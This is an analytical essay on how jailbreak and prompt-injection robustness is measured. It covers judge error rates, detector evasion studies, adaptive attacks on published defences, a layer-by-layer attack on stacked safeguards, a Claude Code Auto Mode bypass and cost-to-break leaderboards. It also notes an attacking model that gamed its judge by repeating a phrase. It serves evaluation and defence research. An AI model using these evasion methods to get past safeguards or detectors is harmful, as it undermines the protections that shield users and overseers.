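measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

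Suppose two systems each give a harmful answer to half of all attacks, so a is 0.5. On the first system's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08, or 46%. On the second system's answers, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. A buyer who saw the two scores would prefer the first system, but only because the judge labels fewer of its answers harmful.

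The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put the same attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. In the same study, judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

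If the two error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For both systems above, this gives 0.30/0.60, or 50%. But the correction needs separate error rates for each combination of system and kind of attack. To estimate them, a study must have people label a sample of answers from every combination, and few studies do this.

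The judge's errors cancel in this formula when a equals FPR / (FPR + miss rate), where the miss rate is 1 − TPR. Below that value the judge overstates attack success, which makes the system look weaker than it is, and above it the judge understates success. A good safeguard fails rarely, so a is low and false positives are usually the larger worry when testing one.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) shows how easily the direction of a judge's error can be mistaken. Two experts checked the paper's automated judge on 270 responses and found 26 misses and 10 false alarms. The paper reports these as 9.6% and 3.7% of all 270 responses, but the formula requires misses as a share of harmful responses and false alarms as a share of harmless ones. The paper's other figures imply about 195 harmful and 75 harmless responses, so both error rates are about 13%, and the errors cancel out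 when half the responses are harmful. In the sample, about 72% were harmful and the judge undercounted them, which fits the paper's description of its success rates as conservative lower bounds. For a model with a true rate of 10%, however, the same judge would report about 21%.

### How reliable the judges are

Most large tests now use a language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack, and found that four widely used judges did little better than chance. One judge correctly classified about 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests, and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for "harmful" did not help much.

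To save labour, people labelled only answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with it in 1,437 cases and disagreed in 5,205, so only about 22% of the flagged answers were harmful (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). This selection left out most of the outright refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The accuracy of the other four judges was therefore close to chance on the hard cases, and would have been higher on a complete set of answers. The method also cannot reveal successes that the first judge missed, so its corrections can lower success rates but not raise them.

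False alarms are especially misleading when testers count a goal as met after one flagged answer. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 independent answers is 98%. With that many answers per goal, the model appears to fail on nearly every goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar effect with an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

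Other audits found errors in the opposite direction. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked 84 responses on which the automated judge and the original human label disagreed, without knowing what either had decided. They confirmed 58 successes that the judge had missed and 8 that it had wrongly counted. In the other 18 cases, the original human label was wrong. Nobody rechecked the responses on which the judge and the human label agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed.

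An attack's success is easier to judge when it leaves evidence. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested attacks on agents, where a judge can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. Its two judges agreed with a manual audit 94% and 98% of the time. In the audited samples, the judges' only errors were counting failed attacks as successes. It is much harder to judge whether a chatbot's explanation would help a criminal, and people disagree about it too.

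The judge in the MLCommons benchmark wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of violating ones. According to the formula, a judge with those error rates would produce a success rate of at least 37.9%, even if no attack worked. The benchmark's published rate is 18.65%, so the error rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. They come from 859 labelled responses to only 15 requests, and those responses were probably harder to judge than average.

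Maple and colleagues say that their absolute rates are not precise, and they grade models relative to a reference system so that errors common to all of them partly cancel. But they note that errors may differ between models and between attacks. Disguised requests tend to produce odd-looking answers, which the judge may misgrade more often than baseline answers, so some of the 7.57-point gap could be judging error.

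One easy precaution is to run two judges over the same responses. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) does this for automated red-teaming tools and uses the disagreements to find kinds of attack for which the reported success rate is unstable. Agreement between judges is less informative, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Judges sometimes disagree because they define harm differently. The human labellers in that study counted an answer as harmful if the model was willing to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked. MLCommons counts an answer as violating if it gives practical help or, for most kinds of harm, if it treats the harmful act as acceptable. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) ran 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and got a success rate of 22.6%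 with a yes-or-no count. It argues that this count understates the weakness because it misses answers that leak part of the information, which a four-level scale picks up. The threat model has to specify how much help is too much, because better judging cannot settle whether a partial leak is a failure.

### A controlled test of six detectors

Tests of detectors seem to avoid the problem of judging whether an attack succeeded. If every input is malicious, each "benign" label is a miss, and nobody has to interpret an answer. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) used this design in one of the most systematic tests so far of detectors that companies have shipped.

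The team altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, using twelve kinds of changes to the characters and eight kinds of changes to the words. The word changes used methods from research on fooling classifiers. The team then tested the altered prompts on six detectors: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard, two versions of Protect AI's detector, and one detector each from Nvidia and Vijil. Azure Prompt Shield is a commercial service that the team could test only as a black box.

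The study tested every detector on the same prompts and the same families of alteration, which is its main strength. In some combinations of detector and alteration, 100% of the malicious prompts got through. This is strong evidence that shipped detectors have serious holes, and it doesn't depend on small differences between percentages.

The study gives much weaker support to any ranking of the six detectors. Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's version 2 swap ranks depending on whether the attacker alters characters or words. A single average would hide this and would also depend on the mix of attacks. For example, one detector might miss 70% of character-level attacks and 10% of word-level ones, while another misses 20% and 40%. If twelve of twenty equally weighted attack families were character-level and the rest word-level, the average miss rates would be 46% and 28%, and the second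 detector would rank higher. If only a quarter of the families were character-level, the averages would be 25% and 35%, and the first would rank higher. Nobody knows what mix real attackers use, and they would presumably favour whatever works against the detector they face.

As with chatbots, the absolute success rates need to be compared with a baseline, which is how often the detector misses the original prompts. Azure Prompt Shield caught only 58.92% of the original injections. About 41% got past it unaltered, so part of its "attack success rate" on altered prompts is not due to the alterations. For jailbreaks, the word-level attacks succeeded barely more often than the original prompts. With 78 jailbreaks, each prompt changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Small differences from the baseline therefore mean little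 without results for each prompt.

For the injections, subtracting the baseline rate from the altered rate doesn't give the effect of the attack, because the percentages seem to have different denominators. The baseline percentages generally fit 650 prompts, while the word-level percentages fit 476. For example, a detection rate of 58.92% matches 383 prompts out of 650, but no whole number out of 476 gives that figure, since 280 would be 58.82% and 281 would be 59.03%.

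Azure Prompt Shield missed 267 of the 650 original prompts. If the 476 prompts are among those 650, its baseline miss rate on them could be anywhere from about 20% (93 missed, if it missed all 174 of the others) to 56% (267 missed, if it caught all 174). A 60% success rate for the altered prompts would be a big increase over 20% but almost none over 56%. The cleanest measure would leave out every prompt that the detector had already missed and count how many of the rest got through after being altered.

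Another of the study's findings is less affected by this problem. Hackett and colleagues used open detectors, whose internals they could inspect, to work out which words in a prompt mattered most to the classification. This information raised the success rate of word-level attacks on black-box targets. The comparison is between two versions of an attack on the same detector, so the detector's baseline weakness should affect both about equally. The finding suggests that keeping a detector's internals secret gives limited protection when similar detectors are open to inspection.

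The team scored only malicious inputs, so the results don't measure false positives and are unsafe to rely on when choosing repairs. A vendor could lower its miss rate by blocking any text with unusual characters, and this test would record the improvement but not the harmless messages that were also blocked.

To succeed, an attack must also work on the model behind the detector, which has to understand the altered prompt and act on it. Hackett and colleagues write that their alterations preserve the prompts' adversarial usefulness, but they did not measure this rigorously. They also did not test their claim that people would miss some of the changes. The MLCommons results give some reason to doubt that altered prompts remain as effective. Attacks that encoded the request or altered its surface form drew unsafe answers 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates.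 Maple and colleagues suggest that models may have failed to decode some of the encoded requests. The evasion rate is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how often the same prompts would succeed against a whole system, where the model may also refuse.

Some of the products have changed since the test. The first version of the paper appeared on April 15, 2025, and Meta released a successor, Prompt Guard 2, later that month. Protect AI's version 1 was already out of date, since the test included version 2. Azure Prompt Shield is a hosted service that Microsoft can update without renaming it, so the 58.92% applies only to the version running at the time of the test. A better score on the same prompts would not prove that a newer version is stronger in general, because developers can train a detector on any attacks they have seen. Maple and colleagues keep the MLCommons attacks secret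 to make such training harder.

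## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Keeping a test's attacks secret stops developers from building a defence around them, but those attacks are still not tailored to the defence being tested. A real attacker can watch how a defence behaves and write new attacks to beat it. Security researchers call someone who does this an adaptive attacker.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to existing prompt injection defences, which learn to recognise specific patterns of attack and do not check whether a planted instruction has anything to do with the user's task. The same instruction can then get through in an unfamiliar form, and a fixed test set containing only familiar forms will not reveal this.

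An adaptive attacker tries an input, observes the response, revises whatever has come closest to working and tries again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe this loop as the structure that most adaptive attacks share, whether a person, a language model or an optimisation program carries them out. The attacker learns little from a flat refusal, but can tell that the last change helped if a detector's score drops from 0.9 to 0.7.

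### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, ran loops of this kind against 12 defences from the research literature and from vendors. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the defences add instructions or markers to the model's prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, and four are detectors. The last two depend on a secret. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions, they probably came from instructions in the text it read, so MELON raises an alarm.

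The three prompting defences gave almost no protection against an adaptive attacker. Attacks succeeded against two of them in more than 95% of agent scenarios, and against the third, a jailbreak defence, on 98% of harmful requests. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, did little better. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a standard set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. Attackers who knew how MELON worked defeated it in 95% of scenarios on one model.

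The team did not try to make the attacks efficient, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. In practice, the attacks did not need many queries. The main method for attacking agents was a search in which one language model proposed changes to an attack and another graded the results, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model behind it. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A second method trained the attacking model itself, using 32 sessions of five tries for each test case.

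The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker will exploit flaws in the judge that scores it as readily as flaws in the defence. In one test, the attacking model found that it could raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a general quirk of language models, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence.

The 12 defences leave out an important kind, in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, so a planted instruction arrives too late to change it. Nasr and colleagues skipped these designs because their attack would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen, though they add that such designs suit fewer tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues,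 2026) discusses a wider group of systems that enforce fixed rules outside the model. Several of these reportedly stop almost all attacks in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for agents. However, AgentDojo supplies only fixed attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the systems resist adaptive ones.

### Results for detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors on AgentDojo: Protect AI's, PIGuard, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor. They used 80 scenarios in which an agent handles messages, travel bookings or office work. The table gives results for two of the models they placed behind the detectors. The attack columns show the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, first with AgentDojo's standard template and then with the search. The "tasks" columns show how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

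| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search | GPT-5 Mini, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |

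The results for GPT-5 Mini show the problem with fixed attacks most clearly. The template never worked on this model, even with no detector, so any detector placed in front of it would get a perfect score. The search broke the same unprotected model in three of four scenarios.

The first row is also the baseline for judging the detectors. Prompt Guard failed, lowering the search's success rate only from 100% to 94%. PIGuard made the largest difference on both models, but it also cut the number of tasks Gemini completed by nearly half. Protect AI's detector reduced Gemini's completed tasks just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Its rows are not quite comparable with the others, because the team left out some attack goals that the detector had accidentally made impossible. With about 80 scenarios, the difference between 75% and 81% could also easily be chance.

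Tuning the detectors to catch more attacks would probably mean losing even more useful work. Many of the inputs that got through read like ordinary office notes, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag them without also blocking many harmless inputs.

### Contests between people and defences

The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. It covered ten models and five defences, and participants did not know which defences they might face. According to the paper, participants beat every challenge.

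On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison counts the participants as a single attacker and gives the search only one run per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that a crowd finds weaknesses that one automated search misses, but it doesn't show that a typical human tester would.

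Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a detector, and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard added. The detector probably didn't help the attackers, so the increase more likely reflects who took part and how they practised. A contest can show that a defence is breakable, but its success rate per submission is a poor measure of how much the defence helps.

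In larger contests, attacks also rarely succeeded, but every model failed at least once. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or roughly 3%, succeeded. Dziemian (2026), writing for the security company Gray Swan, reports on a later contest in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts against 13 models and broke all of them.

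### Separating adaptation from repetition

An adaptive test usually allows more tries than the fixed test it replaces, so its higher success rate may come from repetition as well as learning. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, shows how hard the two effects can be to separate. Language models attacked other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see earlier responses and change its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defender treated each round as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

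If each try has a 1% chance of success, 15 independent tries succeed at least once 14% of the time (1 − 0.99^15). Repetition alone could therefore explain much of the rise. A first-round rate of 0% doesn't rule this out, because the benchmark's 945 recorded conversations average 315 per defender, and zero successes in 315 tries is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. A control attacker that made 15 tries without seeing any responses would show how much of the rise comes from repetition.

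Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, come closer to such a control. They attacked eight defences for agents using 100 test cases and two small open-weight models. For two of the defences, they compared attacks optimised without regard to the defence with attacks optimised to get past it. The first defence blocks text that a language model scores as improbable. Optimising attacks to get past it raised the success rate from 24% to 76% of cases on one model and from 22% to 61% on the other. The second defence rewords incoming text, and the rates there rose from 53% to 79% and from 8% to 54%, respectively. Both sets of attacks were heavily optimised, so these gains are good evidence that knowing the defence helps the attacker.

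Adapted attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence that Zhan and colleagues tested. Protect AI's detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% and 10% of the adapted ones on the two models. The attackers had white-box access to the models and the defences, which few outsiders would have for a commercial product. The researchers tested each defence separately and did not measure how much the defences hindered ordinary users.

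Jain and colleagues also found that using three attacker models together uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best one alone, so a clean result against a single automated attacker leaves many possible attacks untested. Results also depended on the scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. Those two figures appear to rest on 15 conversations each, and their confidence intervals, 36% to 80% and 1% to 30%, are wide but do not overlap.

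### Attacking layers one at a time

An input that fools one layer of safeguards may still fail at the next. To see how much this helps, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a system with a detector on the input, an open-weight model, and a detector on the output. They set the detectors to block 15% of harmless requests, which they consider impractically strict for most uses, so the settings favoured the defence. Their strongest standard attack, which rephrased each harmful request up to 40 times, never succeeded on a set of requests for unambiguously dangerous help.

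The team then worked out how to defeat each layer separately and combined the results into a single input. The best of the four combinations they tried succeeded on 71% of the same requests.

The method depends on seeing which layer blocked an attempt. A lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 300 tries. Similarly, layers multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker can't tell how far an attempt got. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every layer each time, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer blocked the attempt. The four companies that tested GPT-6 Astra had much the same advantage as an attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt, but found nothing that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

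An attacker without this information can prepare on a substitute. McKenzie and colleagues developed a version of the attack on a different layered system and then tried it on the target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. The final attack needed 40 queries to the target per request. This figure slightly understates the difficulty, because the team saved time by checking candidate attacks against the target's individual detectors, which a real outsider could not do. They say this version would also have failed if the output detector had checked the answer while the model was still writing it.

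The layers did provide some protection. Even the best staged attack succeeded less often than simple rephrasing did against the model with no detectors.

### Claude Code's Auto Mode

A dispute from August 2026 shows how a perfect score and a successful attack can both be genuine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users grew tired of the requests and approved them without much attention. Auto Mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, which is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto Mode became the default for new sessions on most plans on August 14.

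Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. With Auto Mode on, Claude Opus 5 and two other Claude models each withstood all 720 attempts.

The zero-failure formula gives two upper bounds for this result, depending on what counts as a trial. With 720 independent trials, the bound is 0.42%, which applies to the average success rate over many more runs of the same 72 scenarios. For a claim about similar attacks in general, each scenario is one trial, and the bound for 72 trials is 4.1%. About 1 in 25 scenarios of the same kind could therefore have broken Auto Mode, perhaps every time, and the test might still have recorded no successful attacks.

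In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), published on August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) asked Claude Code to summarise a website built for the attack. The agent ran the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of trials. Rehberger acknowledges that the sample was tiny. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three out of five for the main attack, and three and four out of five for two versions of a variant. A 95% confidence interval for three out of five is about 23% to 88%. Two weeks earlier, veganmosfet's *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (2026) had reported a separate targeted attack that worked in six of ten trials.

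A small sample is enough here, because if Rehberger's attack had a 0.42% chance of working on each run, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. This contradicts neither bound, because both apply only to attacks like those in Trajectory Labs' set, and Rehberger's was not one of them. The attacks in the set were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while Rehberger designed an attack for the product as it stood, with the 0.00% result in mind.

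It was arguably also a different kind of attack. The programmer Simon Willison first discussed it as a prompt injection, then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison (2026) explains that the contents of the agent's environment turned its own steps into an exploit. A scan for planted instructions might have had nothing to find. This distinction matters when reading a success rate for prompt injection.

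Trajectory Labs' test also provides little evidence about Auto Mode. When the Claude models ran with no permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about 2 times in 2,160 if all three models faced the full set, so Auto Mode had almost nothing left to stop. The attacks worked better against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. A Claude model that the attacks often broke would be a better positive control for Auto Mode. Opus 4.7 may have been one, but Anthropic gives no figure for it.

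Another test in the same announcement found more failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, wrote attacks designed to expose the classifier's mistakes. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

Anthropic's written claims were more careful than some of its spoken ones. The announcement warns that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk and advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying at a conference some weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A test of 72 scenarios could not support that claim. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report of the attack as "Informative" and named isolation as the real security boundary. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports the company's position that the behaviour is working as designed.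 Rehberger also recommends isolation, so the two sides largely agree on the practical advice.

### Whether these tests are too generous to the attacker

Few real attackers get hundreds of tries and a full description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers traditionally assume a knowledgeable attacker with ample computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the limits of a particular attacker. Their results also suggest that knowledge of the defence matters less than one might expect. On the model where a full description of MELON gave the search a 95% success rate, it had already reached 76% without being told that MELON was in use.

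The feedback given to attackers in these tests is a more serious concern. The search received each detector's confidence score, and contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as they happened. Someone who plants text on a web page sees none of this when a stranger's agent reads it, but they can get much of the same information by subscribing to a commercial agent and practising on it.

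Real services also ban accounts, which the laboratory experiments did not simulate. A user who sends hundreds of failed requests for help with a weapon may lose the account before finding one that works, so the published rates probably overstate the danger from that kind of attacker. Bans are less effective against attacks prepared elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues think monitoring would be less likely to catch their transferred attack, because it sends so few queries to the target. In a prompt injection, the account that reads the planted text belongs to the victim, so banning it would not stop the attacker. Testers could simulate bans by ending a campaign after a set number of flagged attempts.

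A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attacks. The staged attack in *STACK* took 507 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to prepare, about three weeks on a single chip, which may deter some attackers. The transferred version took 15 hours. A success rate alone cannot show whether such differences in resources matter, which is a reason to measure directly the resources an attack requires.

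The detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study added little work for the attacker. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 with no detector to 21 with Prompt Guard and 46 with PIGuard. An automated search can easily make 33 more queries. But these medians exclude the scenarios that the search never broke, which were 29% of the scenarios for PIGuard, so its median understates the protection it gave.

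## Comparisons of shipped products by the cost and time needed to break them

Attackers who could adapt and had enough tries broke nearly every defence in the tests above, so testers can no longer tell strong products from weak ones by whether they can be broken, but can still compare the money, time or skill needed to break them. Safes have long been rated this way, by how many minutes they withstand attack with specified tools.

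The cost of breaking a product is easy to compare with a threat model, because most attackers have limited resources. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to defeat will stop someone with $500 but not an intelligence service. A success rate per attempt is harder to use this way, because the attacker's overall chance of success also depends on how many attempts they get.

Testers can measure only the cost of the methods they use. If they break a system for $300, the cost of breaking it is at most $300. If they fail, they learn something about the cost of their own method but very little about the cost of a better one.

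### Four flagship models under the same attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the cost of breaking four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Its technical report, the *AI Security Leaderboard*, describes 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions whose answers are dangerous in themselves, and the other half openly state a harmful aim.

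FAR.AI built the attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Few techniques work alone, so the team combined them, with more than 100 million combinations possible. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. None of these attacks changed in response to the target, because FAR.AI left adaptive attacks for a later version.

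FAR.AI calls a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field. Trying every combination on every request would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team worked in stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per field. If a combination succeeded at least half the time, the team tried it on 24 more, and if it again reached half, the team ran the full set.

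| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

The failures of Grok and Gemini are solid evidence. In every field, the automated judge wrongly counted fewer than 8% of failed attacks as successes, so its errors could not have lifted a useless technique to 75%. Expertise also made a large difference. On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal in at least one field, compared with 77% of the expert's, which were not tailored to any model. An experienced attacker would therefore need to test only one or two combinations. In August, a separate ranking by the security vendor F5, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap,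 security is not* (2026), also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. To meet it, a model must withstand known or easily found versions of these fixed attacks in all five fields. FAR.AI treats the standard as a minimum, so a model can meet it and still be insecure. Failure means that the model lacks defences competitors already use.

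### The biology results and the judge

FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. In the notes to a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, suggests this is because developers started with biology, their voluntary commitments focused on it, and harmful questions are easier to distinguish from legitimate ones in that field.

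The judge may be another part of the explanation, because it missed 33% of real successes in biology but only 11% in cyberattacks. If those rates applied to every answer, a technique that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, below the 54 needed to count as universal. A technique that worked on every cyberattack request would score about 64. FAR.AI's single threshold is therefore stricter in biology.

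The 33% comes from only 60 answers, with a confidence interval of 23% to 46%. The misses may also be concentrated among borderline answers, which a strong jailbreak would produce less often. Ten of the expert's combinations met the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so it could be met. Still, the clean results in biology are weaker evidence than those in cyberattacks.

FAR.AI has no estimate of how often the judge misses a success on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It checked the judge on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but that sample contained no confirmed success from either. FAR.AI argues that the judge's errors do not affect comparisons between models, but its evidence on missed successes comes entirely from Grok 4.3 and Gemini, where the judge missed 23% and 25% of successes, respectively. Harmful answers from a Claude or GPT model with its safeguards switched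 off would have given FAR.AI known successes to test the judge on.

### How FAR.AI estimated the prices

The prices for Grok and Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing what the team spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The random search on Grok found 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 each, for a total of about $3,700. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok on cyberattacks alone. These prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

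An average can mislead, because ten jailbreaks may be ten versions of one idea, and an attacker needs only one. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, for an imaginary attacker who takes combinations in random order. The attacker tries each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests, enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The search ends at the first confirmed universal jailbreak. Roughly,

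cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

In the field of cyberattacks, this method gives a cost of $206 for Grok, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick first test. The first method gave $24, which made cyberattacks Grok's cheapest field, whereas both of the other figures make it the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok was broken. The order of the models stayed the same at every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar figures.

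Neither method gives a price when no jailbreak works, so FAR.AI used the rule of three to calculate a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that share, an attacker drawing from the same pool would test about 333 combinations on average before finding one that works. FAR.AI multiplied this number by the cost of testing each combination to get a lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of finding a jailbreak.

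FAR.AI interprets this figure as 95% confidence that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200, if a universal jailbreak exists. The calculation supports only a weaker claim about what attackers would spend on average. If the true share were 3 in 1,000, about 63% of attackers would spend less than the average, and a lucky one would succeed on the first try.

The floor also provides little information about any particular model. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for Claude and GPT in all five fields and for Grok and Gemini in biology, even though its formula includes each model's own price per attempt. For Grok, the figure looks much too high. By the rule of three, the floor should be about a third of the money spent without success, which would be only about $1,200 even if the entire $3,700 had gone towards biology. Claude and GPT can't be checked this way because there is no average price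 from which to calculate the spending.

Even a correct lower bound would apply only to attackers who choose at random from these 67 techniques and learn nothing from refusals. It would also overstate the cost for someone who needs one answer rather than a reusable technique.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how many working hours it takes to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's team had broken every model it tried. One model took about 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Times also varied within a single model, from about five hours for requests about biological misuse to about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from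 about 30 minutes to about five hours.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The team broke the 10-minute model with a public attack it already knew, so that figure includes almost no time spent looking for an attack. The team also develops more sophisticated attacks as defences improve, so an hour of its work in 2026 may achieve more than an hour did in 2024.

Luck also affects these times. If each figure comes from one search with the same chance of success in every minute, two equally strong models would give times that differ by a factor of at least 10 in about 18% of comparisons, and by a factor of at least 42 in about 5%. The gap between 30 minutes and five hours is therefore weak evidence that one company's safeguards are better, while the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is harder to attribute to chance.

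In April 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. FAR.AI tested the same model about two months later and found no universal jailbreak. Its fixed attacks may have been weaker than the institute's. OpenAI had also updated the safeguards between the two tests, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

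### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

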